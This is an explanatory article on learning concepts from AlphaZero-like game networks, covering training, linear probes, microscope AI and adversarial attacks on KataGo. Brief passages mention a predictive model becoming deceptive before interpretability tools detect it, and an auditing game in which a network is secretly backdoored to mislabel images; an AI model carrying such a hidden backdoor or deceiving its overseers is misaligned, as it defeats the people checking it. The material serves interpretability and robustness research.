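# Learning from superhuman reinforcement learning systems: extracting their concepts and tracing how they are computed

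## Superhuman game systems and the proposal to learn from their insides

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a level no human can match. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, introduced it in 2017. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, gets a score for how things turned out, and is adjusted to make high-scoring actions more likely. Its makers gave it the rules of each game but no human games to copy, opening books or advice about what pieces are worth. Everything it learned beyond the rules is stored in the numbers that make up its neural network. A small group of researchers has been trying to find ideas in the network that strong human players lack, teach people those ideas, and work out how the network computes them.

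Chess programs had beaten world champions long before AlphaZero. Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, scored positions using features written by human experts, and made up for the crudeness of those scores by searching enormous numbers of positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match in which AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. To win with nearly a thousand times fewer positions, AlphaZero must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine or at judging them. Its network does both, which is the basic reason to think the network contains knowledge worth extracting. The same design also worked for chess, shogi and Go, and the textbook *Learning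 to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong.

### How AlphaZero trains itself

The network takes a position *s* as input. Its policy head gives a vector **p** of probabilities, one for each possible move. Its value head gives a number *v* that predicts the game's result, from −1 (loss) to 0 (draw) to +1 (win). In symbols, (**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*), where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters.

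Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) refines those outputs by exploring continuations from the current position, one simulation at a time. At each position, a simulation favours moves that have had few visits, that the policy head rates as likely, and that have led to good values in earlier simulations. When it reaches the edge of the explored tree, the network evaluates the position there, and the search adds that value to the averages for the moves that led to it. In the training runs described in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the program ran 800 simulations before each move. It then picks its move using a new set of probabilities, **π**, based on each move's share of the visits.

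Since the visits pile up on moves that survived some checking, **π** is usually a little better than **p**. AlphaZero's training exploits exactly this gap. The program plays both sides of a game, stores every position with its **π**, and at the end adds the result *z*. It then adjusts θ to make this quantity smaller:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The middle term penalizes differences between the policy head's output and the search's, and the last keeps the parameters from growing too large.

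A made-up position with two legal moves shows what the middle term does. Suppose the policy head gives a quiet retreat 0.9 and a queen sacrifice 0.1, but the search spends 60 percent of its visits on the sacrifice because the positions after it turn out well. The middle term is then about 1.42. If training moves the policy head to 0.4 for the retreat and 0.6 for the sacrifice, the term falls to 0.67, its minimum for this split of visits. In similar positions, the network then favors the sacrifice from the start, and the search can spend its simulations on what happens afterwards.

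Then the loop repeats with the improved network. McGrath and colleagues put the latest copy of the network into the self-play games every 1,000 training steps. They also added random noise to the policy head's probabilities so that odd-looking moves were sometimes tried. In the original experiment, by Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips.

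Nothing in the formula rewards the network for playing like a person or organising its knowledge like one, so any resemblance to human chess ideas would be an empirical finding. The policy head learns to predict the outcome of a search, so some of what the search calculates must end up compressed into the network, in a form that nobody chose. This does not establish how much the network captures, and AlphaZero's superhuman strength comes from the network and the search together.

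### Reading chess moves

The experiments require only a little chess notation. The board's columns are lettered a to h from White's left to right, and its rows are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight; a pawn has no letter. Nf3 means that a knight moves to f3. An x marks a capture, and a plus sign marks a check, an attack on the king that the opponent must answer at once. Qxh7+ means that the queen captures whatever is on h7 and gives check. A check that the opponent cannot answer is checkmate, which ends the game. A "mate in one" is a position in which the player to move can give checkmate immediately. A ply is a move by one side.

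### Layers, activations and directions

The network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 20 layers. Its input is 119 grids, each 8 by 8 like the board, which record where every kind of piece stands now and where it stood over the previous seven plies, along with other information such as castling rights. Each layer computes an adjustment to the previous layer's output and adds it to that output. The result is a stack of 256 grids of the same size, whose 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers are the layer's activations for that position. The policy head and the value head take the last layer's activations as input.

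Nobody assigned a meaning to any of these numbers, and single activations are often hard to interpret, so most of the research works with directions. The 16,384 activations for a position mark a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a list of 16,384 weights. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives the position's score, which measures how far it lies along the direction. With three activations instead of 16,384, a position with activations (2, 0, 5) scores 7 along the direction (1, 0, 1), and one with activations (1, 4, 0) scores 1. If positions with, say, an exposed king reliably score high along some direction and other positions score low, that direction may be how the network stores "exposed king". A direction that stands for a concept is called a concept vector.

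In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) treat concepts as directions, which they call a strong assumption. They defend it by noting that it has worked for many concepts in many kinds of network, but concede that they may miss anything the network stores in a more tangled way.

### What counts as a concept, and whose concepts are they?

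The word "concept" has had two meanings in the AlphaZero studies, and the meaning a study uses limits what it can find. For McGrath and colleagues, a concept was a function, written in advance by a person, that takes a position and returns a number. For example, one function returns 1 if the side to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. This definition works well for checking whether the network contains human chess ideas, but it can't be used to find other ideas, because somebody has to have the idea before they can write the function.

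Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who learns what a beak is can use it to identify birds. This definition gives them a practical test: something is a concept if teaching it to another agent, human or machine, helps that agent do better at the task. They narrow the search further to concepts that give rise to a plan, a sequence of moves with a reason behind it. The definition doesn't require a human label, so a concept without a name can qualify.

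They then draw two overlapping circles, H for what humans know and M for what the machine knows. The overlap, M∩H, holds what both know, such as the value of a queen. H−M holds what only humans know. Their target is M−H, the knowledge only the machine has. They complain that most interpretability research has tried to fit M into the overlap. Their usual example from M−H is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero. The move astonished Lee and the commentators.

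Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that humans do not have. They set the first aside and put the other two together in M−H. So a "machine-only" concept may turn out to be a familiar idea in an unfamiliar place, which is still worth learning but is a smaller discovery than the circles suggest. Move 37 shows that the machine found something people had overlooked, but it could have done so by calculation, without any new concept. Schut and colleagues treat the claim that M−H contains something a person could learn as a hypothesis to test. Chess suits the test because centuries of books and recorded games give a fair idea of what H contains, and because ratings and engines can check whether a supposed insight is any good.

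### Microscopes instead of agents

The idea of studying a trained model for its knowledge, instead of putting it to work, predates all of this. Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, had been arguing for it, and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote up his views in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). Olah thought people worried about dangerous AI had accepted too quickly that someone must build agents, systems that act in the world by themselves. His alternative, "microscope AI", is to train a model to predict some body of data, look inside it to see what it has learned, and let humans act on that. The post contrasts this with consulting a system for answers, as when someone uses Google Translate to get translations instead of extracting the knowledge of language inside it.

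A year later, Hubinger reduced the proposal to two steps in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The first is to train a predictive model, using interpretability tools to verify that it is not itself running any optimisation (a search for the best way to achieve some goal). The second is to use the same tools to find out what the model learned, and to use that knowledge to guide human decisions.

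He also listed ways the proposal could fail. It may be impossible to separate modelling from optimising, because a model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" probably has to run some kind of optimisation to do so. Even if they can be separated in theory, the tools might detect optimisation only after the model had become deceptive. Training good predictors looked feasible, but nobody knew how hard it would be to extract what they had learned. Human understanding may also be a poor substitute for an agent. It would work for a small number of big decisions, where it is practical to keep a person involved, but not for fine motor control or huge numbers of small decisions.

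Olah accepted the economic objection. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and was betting mainly on other uses of interpretability. He also expected networks to become harder to understand past human level, where a microscope would be most interesting. He guessed that networks get easier to understand as they approach human ability, because their concepts come to resemble ours, and that beyond it the concepts stay sharp but become alien. When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program that preceded AlphaZero, would fall in this progression, Olah said he could only speculate, but he hoped people could still understand its abstractions with enough effort.

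AlphaZero does not fit Hubinger's proposal neatly, because it is an agent. Its policy head answers the question (what is the best move here?) that Hubinger thought a pure model might be unable to answer safely. Work on AlphaZero therefore skips his first step. This hardly matters for a chess program, which poses little danger. But success with AlphaZero would support only the second half of the proposal, the claim that people can extract useful knowledge from a network. It would provide little evidence about whether microscopes are a safe alternative to agents. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, still count the AlphaZero work as an early case of microscope AI. They add that most scientists cannot yet use the approach, because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself, and few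 people have all three.

### Two reasons to look

Schut and colleagues want to advance human knowledge. The earlier version of their study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the example of a system that diagnoses cancer better than doctors do. The diagnoses are useful by themselves, but medicine would also advance if doctors could learn the reasoning behind them.

Other people are concerned with oversight, because it is hard to supervise a system whose decisions rest on ideas the supervisor doesn't have. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety researchers therefore plan to have AI help oversee sufficiently powerful systems, rather than rely purely on human overseers. One of their examples of a system that surpasses its makers is AlphaFold, whose understanding of proteins far exceeds any human's. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI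 company Anthropic, has argued for understanding the inner workings of AI models before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

Both motives lead people to study the same networks with the same tools, but they require different results. Teaching a grandmaster one new idea from AlphaZero would satisfy the first motive, even if the method missed fifty others. It would do little for the second, oversight, because an idea the method missed may be the dangerous one. Olah's team devised an "auditing game" to develop tools that catch problems reliably rather than by luck. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools.

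### Which concepts, and how does the network compute them?

McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network and ended their preprint by asking, "can we go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new?" Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mostly works on language models, admired the study and included follow-ups to it in a long list of open problems. He wanted to see researchers extend it by learning from a superhuman system and by reverse-engineering how the network computes its concepts.

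Finding a concept in a network is a separate task from tracing how the network computes it. A concept vector shows that the network registers an exposed king, and roughly where, but not which pieces and squares led to that result or what the later layers do with it. Sharkey and colleagues divide the whole field in a similar way. Concept-based work starts from an idea and looks for the part of the network that matches it, while reverse engineering breaks the network into components, describes what each one does, and then tests the descriptions. Their best example of why the "how" matters is a small network trained to do modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2), which people do by simple carrying. Researchers knew what the network was computing, but were surprised to find that its method was built from Fourier transforms, a tool for breaking signals into waves.

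Nanda broke his wishes down into four problems and graded them for difficulty, from A for the easiest to D for the hardest.

| Problem | Task | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | Repeat some of the AlphaZero analysis on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same method | B–C |
| 8.2 | Try the same on an open-source Go program of the AlphaZero type | C–D |
| 8.3 | Train a small AlphaZero on a simple game such as tic-tac-toe and analyse that | C–D |
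| 8.4 | Find out how the Leela network computes some feature, starting near its first or last layers | D |

Nanda warned that a problem rated B here would be harder than a B elsewhere on his list. He expected some progress, since these systems are neural networks and the usual techniques should work on them, but he thought they would be harder to reverse-engineer than ordinary networks. This is partly because of how they are trained. A language model learns from a fixed set of text, whereas in reinforcement learning the value of an action depends on what the system will do next, so the first step of a long plan is only worth taking if the later steps follow. The data the system learns from also changes as it improves. Nanda suspected that this leaves the finished network with "vestigial organs", machinery that helped early in training but now does nothing, which an investigator could waste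 weeks explaining. There was also very little earlier work to build on. He knew of two main papers that had tried to reverse-engineer such systems, and his own software for this work ran without modification only on GPT-style language models.

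## Choosing a system, and what its games alone already teach

A researcher working through Nanda's list must first pick a network. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's, so the people who have studied it worked at DeepMind or with it. Everyone else uses open programs built on the same method. For chess, they use Leela Chess Zero (Lc0). For Go, they usually use KataGo, the strongest Go program anyone can download, or the older Leela Zero, which is a different program from Lc0 despite the name.

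The open programs differ from AlphaZero in ways that can mislead an investigator. KataGo's developer gave it some hand-written inputs, including one that marks stones the opponent can capture in a "ladder", a zigzag chase that Go beginners learn. Someone who finds ladders inside KataGo has therefore partly found what a human put there. With Lc0's recent networks, the problem is how they were trained. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Leela-CF, a network trained on a fixed set of games that an earlier Lc0 network had played against itself. Leela-CF learned to imitate that earlier network plus its search, and never learned from games of its own.

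A big advantage of KataGo is that its developer releases checkpoints, copies of the network saved throughout its training. Researchers can use them to see when a concept appears, or to compare the network before and after a change in its training.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

AlphaZero's network is convolutional, so at each layer a square takes in information from the squares next to it. *Transformer Progress* (2024), from Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), gives the example of a piece on h8. Information about it needs at least seven layers to reach a1, in the opposite corner, although a bishop can cross that diagonal in one move. Lc0's transformers, which share the design behind modern language models, treat each of the 64 squares as a token. A mechanism called attention lets every square take in information from every other square within a single layer.

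This helps interpretability too. Activations in these transformers belong to particular squares, so a researcher can study what the network computes at f7 as well as about the whole position. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) chose an Lc0 transformer called BT4 to try to trace moves through an entire network.

The other choice is the system's size. A small agent trained on a simple puzzle is much easier to analyze, but people have little to learn from it. A superhuman chess program doesn't have to be enormous, though. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) used a small Lc0 network that searched only 1,500 positions per move, and estimated its strength at about 3,050 on a scale tied to human ratings, where the best humans are around 3,000. The estimate is indirect because it relies on games against a limited version of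 Stockfish and on another source's comparison of Stockfish with humans.

### How strong is the network without its search?

Most interpretability work studies the network by itself, which is much weaker than the combination of network and search that beats every human.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 75 points gives about 0.6 and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players rated in the same pool. The same player can get very different ratings in different pools. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, for example, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish's judgments. On the chess website Lichess, it earned a rating of 2,299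 against bots and 2,895 against people.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Lc0, each with and without search. Monroe and colleagues later ran their own tournament and put its ratings on the same scale by including the same Stockfish imitator. The policy-only players choose the move to which the policy head gives the highest probability. The value-only players use the value head to score the position after each legal move, then choose the move with the best score.

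| Network | Policy only | Value only | With 400 simulations | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Lc0, network T82 | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Lc0, convolutional network once used in tournaments | 2,096 | 2,168 | not measured | Monroe and colleagues |
| Lc0, transformer Leela-CF | 2,374 | 2,466 | not measured | Monroe and colleagues |

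Searching with 400 simulations adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy head and 566 to T82's. By the formula, AlphaZero's policy head would score about 2 points in a hundred games against AlphaZero with search, and T82's would score about 4 against T82 with search. The 400 simulations are a tiny fraction of the search AlphaZero used against Stockfish. The Elo gaps roughly measure how much of the search the policy head does not learn in training.

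Ruoss and colleagues call T82 convolutional, but Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe a T82 transformer with the same width and number of layers. T82 is probably a transformer, since Sandmann and colleagues worked directly on the network's internals. If so, only the table's last two rows clearly compare designs. There, the transformer's policy head leads by 278 points with slightly fewer parameters. The Leela Chess Zero team reported a similar lead, nearly 300 points, for BT4 over the team's best convolutional network.

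None of these tournament ratings can be compared directly with a human's. The closest comparison comes from Lichess, where a bot that used only an Lc0 policy head reached over 2,600 in fast games. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes this as clearly below the best humans but far above most amateurs. Sandmann and colleagues tested T82's policy head on the same site and got ratings of 2,306 in bullet (the fastest games), 2,099 in blitz and 2,237 in rapid. The gap of hundreds of points between similar networks is less alarming than it looks, given how much the Stockfish imitator's rating changed with different opponents.

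With search, Lc0 is still among the world's best chess programs. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists Lc0 with BT4 at 4,080 points, give or take 21, and Stockfish 18 at 4,093. Those ratings are for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and come from games between engines, so the difference between 4,080 and 2,374 is meaningless. Monroe and colleagues found that replacing the old convolutional network with Leela-CF added over 100 points to the full engine's rating, and versions of Lc0 with such transformers have beaten Stockfish in several online tournaments.

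Smaller systems depend on search even more. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine trained on a modest budget that scores 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, on the project's own benchmark scale. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

In Go, the network needs less search to play well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) compares KataGo's policy head alone to a top-100 European player, and elsewhere calls it competitive with top professionals. A later KataGo network needed only about 64 simulations per move to surpass the best humans.

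So a strange idea in a chess network might be part of what makes the engine superhuman, or it might be an error that the search corrects before the engine moves. We can't tell which from the network's activations. One partial answer is that the network is stronger than its policy head suggests. The value head plays better in every row of the table, although using it to choose a move means trying every legal move, which is itself a small search. Both heads read from the same layers, so those layers hold more than the policy head's top move reveals. The other answer is to include the search in the method, as Schut and colleagues did.

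### Superhuman on average

A superhuman program can be very bad at particular things, even when it uses search. The best evidence comes from Go, where players take turns placing stones and remove any opposing group they have completely surrounded.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It could query KataGo's network during training but had no access to its parameters. Their first attacker won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then blocked that trick and trained again.

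The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7 percent when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play far above human level. At ten million simulations, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the attacker easily. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent. That estimate then collapses, often one move before the ring is captured.

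Other AlphaZero-like agents have similar trouble. Wang and colleagues discuss work by Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a private replica of AlphaZero and won 90 percent of games against it when it played without search and 65 percent when it ran 800 simulations. Lan and colleagues (2022) instead added two moves to a Go position, chosen so that they barely changed who was winning according to an 800-simulation KataGo, and found that KataGo with fewer than 50 simulations then played badly. Wang and colleagues object that this is unrealistic, because the altered game history implies that KataGo has just chosen a poor move, and because an attacker who could force moves on an opponent would have much simpler ways to win. That objection seems right about winning games, but Lan's result is still a warning for someone who wants to learn from the network, because two nearly irrelevant stones can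 change what it recommends.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack by starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from ring positions. The old attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

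- **More training on ring positions.** A new attacker won 56 percent of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, at 65,536 simulations. Another beat the December 2023 network 91 percent of the time at 512 simulations, with a trick that had nothing to do with rings: KataGo kept giving away two stones for no reason.
- **An arms race.** Over nine rounds, the defender trained against the latest attacker and the attacker trained against the latest defender. The last attacker still won 42 percent at 65,536 simulations. A fresh attacker, trained with under 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent at 512 simulations but only 4 percent at 4,096.
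- **A transformer in place of the convolutional network.** It lost 78 percent of games at 65,536 simulations.

Training KataGo against particular attacks protected it from those attacks but not from new ones. The transformer's failure matters most for choosing a system, because it suggests that the blind spot doesn't come from the convolutional design. The transformer had trained only on games against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since an opponent that shares a program's mistake may never exploit it. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates for chess could be quite different.

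In concept extraction, M−H, the knowledge only the machine has, comes mixed with errors that humans don't make. A direction that stands for "this group is safe" could be accurate in nearly every position but confidently wrong about rings. Checking it against a second engine would not help much if that engine also learned by self-play. Wang and colleagues' attack, trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, another strong program.

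Examining the network's internals did help a little here. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a ring position and on one where a single changed stone broke the ring. The activations were similar until layer 26, where a few channels (grids of activations) differed sharply. A later checkpoint, trained on ring positions, had changed at the same channels. Researchers can use this to choose which channels to study, but it doesn't show what those channels compute.

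### What people learn without opening the network

Players have been learning from these programs for years without interpretability. An engine gives them its top-ranked move, a score and a predicted line of play, and they work out the reasons themselves. Any method that extracts concepts from activations has to teach people something they don't already learn this way.

The best-known attempt in chess is *Game Changer* (2019), in which Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analysed AlphaZero's games and described recurring patterns in its play, such as pushing the pawns at the edges of the board with moves like a4 and h4. Schut and colleagues object that this approach still interprets AlphaZero through human ideas, so it will tend to find what humans can already name. González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta (2022) asked whether human players have been adopting AlphaZero's ideas. Schut and colleagues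 describe work on this question as still preliminary.

Go has better data. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman Go program to compare each move's estimated chance of winning with that of the move the program would have chosen. Professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common and became associated with better decisions.

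A before-and-after comparison can't show that the professionals absorbed new concepts. A player who memorises the program's opening moves will score better without understanding them. A move that no human had played before could still be copied from a program. Other things may have changed over the same years, such as how players train and whom they practise against. The program used to measure improvement is also the same kind as the ones the players learned from, so imitating a machine's mistake could count as an improvement.

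The ring attack gives cleaner evidence. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the attacker's game records and then carried out the attack himself without computer assistance. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. He also beat Leela Zero, and other people have since used ring attacks against several more programs. A memorised sequence of moves wouldn't work against so many different opponents. Pelrine had learned an idea that a machine discovered entirely by studying its games.

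That is a high bar for concept extraction, but someone had to build the attacker first. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness. A program's rare behaviours seldom appear in ordinary games, so examining its internals might be a better way to find them.

To find out, researchers could give two groups of players the same study time and the same engine lines, but use concept vectors to pick the positions for only one group. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether players learned a new concept or learned to copy strong moves. The grandmaster study has the same problem, because its players saw AlphaZero's moves as part of their training.

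## Finding human concepts inside the network

When a method seems to find an idea in AlphaZero that no human has, it is hard to tell whether the idea is real or just noise. Researchers therefore began with ideas that people already have. For example, a simple program can work out whether a king is in check, so researchers can compare a method's output with the right answer in thousands of positions.

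McGrath and colleagues also started there because a closer look at AlphaZero's network would probably be wasted effort if it contained nothing that resembled human chess ideas. This was a real possibility because AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Researchers had already found human concepts in image classifiers and language models, but those networks learned from data that humans had produced, so the concepts might have come from the data.

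### How to train a probe

A probe is a small model that predicts a label from a layer's activations. McGrath and colleagues took some of their labels from Stockfish 8, whose hand-written evaluation has a total score and separate functions for features such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They wrote another 116 functions for features such as forks, pins and pawn structure. They took 100,000 games from a database of human play, removed duplicate positions, and computed every label and activation for the remaining positions. They typically trained a probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000.

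For a concept measured by a number, such as mobility, the probe's prediction is **w** · **z** + *b*. Here **z** is the list of 16,384 activations, **w** is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe converts this sum into a probability. Training leaves AlphaZero's network alone and adjusts only **w** and *b*, to make this quantity small:

average of (prediction − label)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

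The second term penalizes nonzero weights, so most of them end up at zero and the probe relies on a small fraction of the activations. This is called sparse regression. The resulting **w** is a concept vector.

The probe is deliberately simple because a powerful one could compute the concept itself. A large neural network could learn to spot pins from the raw board alone, so we would learn nothing about AlphaZero from its success. A weighted sum can't compute much, so if it succeeds, AlphaZero must have already done most of the computation.

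But a probe can also be too simple. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) describes a network trained to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it. As training went on, the reconstructed positions showed more and more reliably whether White had a queen, but a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting this. The 32 numbers had to contain the information, and a small neural-network probe tracked it better. AlphaZero's layers have much less need to compress, so the problem is probably milder there, but a low score from a linear probe is still weak evidence that a concept is absent.

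### What to compare the score with

For numerical concepts, the score is *r*², measured on positions the probe was not trained on. A probe that always guesses the average gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. A score of 0.75 means the probe's squared errors add up to a quarter of those from always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that 50 percent correct counts as 0 and 100 percent counts as 1.

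These scores mean little by themselves. Everything true of a position is already in the network's input, and no layer can add information about it. What a layer can do is put the information into a form that a weighted sum can read, much as unscrambling a photograph makes it easier to see what is in it without adding anything. So the question is how much easier the concept is to read from the layer than from somewhere else. McGrath and colleagues made three comparisons:

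- **The raw input.** If a probe on the board itself does just as well, the network's computation hasn't made the concept easier to read.
- **An untrained network.** Even random weights turn the 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 new ones, which gives a probe more to work with.
- **Random labels.** If a probe could predict these, it would be able to fit anything. The scores were zero everywhere.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the concept is "the king is exposed" and half of 10,000 test positions have it. A probe on layer 12 is right 89 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that the network learned the concept, because a probe on the raw input is right 86 percent of the time, and one on layer 12 of an untrained network is right 87 percent of the time. On the rescaled measure, the three scores are 0.78, 0.72 and 0.74.

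We may conclude that piece locations predict the label quite well by themselves, perhaps because a king that has castled behind its pawns is usually safe, and that layer 12 preserves this information. Training improved accuracy by only two percentage points. With 10,000 positions, that gain is probably not due to chance, but it could come from something merely correlated with king safety. The network could still represent king safety, though. To find out, we would collect positions where castling is a poor guide to safety, such as castled kings under heavy attack and uncastled kings in no danger. If the input probe drops to 50 percent on these positions and the layer-12 probe still gets 80, the network has computed something that the input probe can't read from the piece locations. If both drop to 50, the original 89 percent came from the castling shortcut.

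### What the network learns, when and where

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept at each layer and at many checkpoints. They plotted the scores against network depth and training time, and called this a "what-when-where plot". They used the same human positions for every checkpoint, so a change in score must come from a change in the network.

| Concept | What the probes found |
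|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | *r*² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 training steps onward |
| Can the player to move capture the enemy queen? | High accuracy, rising over the early layers |
| Could the opponent give checkmate in one move? | High accuracy, rising throughout the network |
| Stockfish's threats score | Fairly low; in the trained network it peaks early and then falls sharply |
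| Stockfish's imbalance score, for combinations of pieces | Readable from early layers but not from the last one |
| Number of pawns on the same colour squares as a bishop | Low even at its best |
| Number of pieces each player has | Trivial to read everywhere, including from the raw input |

The total score is the most impressive result, because it combines many judgments and the probes could hardly read it early in training. The piece count shows why the comparison with the input matters, since its high scores are not evidence of what AlphaZero learned.

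The low scores are harder to interpret. The network might not compute Stockfish's threats, or it might compute them but weigh them differently. The sparse probe might also miss information that the activations contain. Suppose one grid of activations has a high value at the enemy queen's square whenever the queen can be captured. A sparse probe may put its few weights on the squares where queens most often get captured and miss the others. McGrath and colleagues suspect that something like this hurts the pawn concepts most, because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other piece. They could predict more specific threats well from the activations, which suggests that the threats score isn't low because the network ignores threats.

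If a concept's score falls in later layers, the network may have used the concept and then discarded it, or later layers may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Either way, someone who examined only the last layer would miss the concept.

The probe's errors can be informative too. McGrath and colleagues looked at the roughly one in 2,000 positions where their probe for the total score was most wrong. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the moves that follow. This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, so they didn't pick it for its clear result.

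### A burst of learning around 32,000 steps

In many of the plots, scores stay low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rise quickly. AlphaZero's opening play changes at about the same time. At the start of training, the policy head gives the four replies c5, c6, e5 and e6 to White's opening move e4 a combined probability of 20 percent, as expected when all 20 legal moves are equally likely. McGrath and colleagues found that this combined probability grew rapidly after 25,000 steps and reached 80 percent.

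They also asked which human concepts predict the value head's output. This reverses the method, because the concepts are now the input:

predicted value = tanh(**w** · **c** + *b*)

The list **c** holds the concept values for a position, and tanh squeezes the total to between −1 and +1. When **c** contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled near the piece values in chess books after about 128,000 training steps. When it contained Stockfish's broader concepts, the weights for material and space were the first to differ clearly from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their weights grew substantially only from 32,000 steps onward. Imbalance never mattered much, which fits with the probes' failure to read it from the last layer.

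This regression shows that a formula containing king safety gives similar answers to the value head. It doesn't use the network's activations, so it can't show that the value head itself uses king safety. Other evidence on the timing came from Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, who reviewed games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games, which Kramnik attributed to the older version's crude evaluation of material. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

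When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero again from a different random start, the plots looked much the same, but its openings differed. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the most heavily analysed openings, two of four training runs gave about 90 percent of the probability to the reply Nf6, and the other two gave over 85 percent to a6. So networks with similar scores on human concepts can still give most of the probability to different moves.

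### Other games and other engines

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an AlphaZero-style agent that plays the game. As Pálsson and Björnsson summarise their results, concepts for short-term endgame planning were easiest to read from the final layers, and concepts for long-term planning from the middle ones. The search also discovered concepts before the network learned to encode them. The search should come first, because AlphaZero trains the network to imitate what the search finds.

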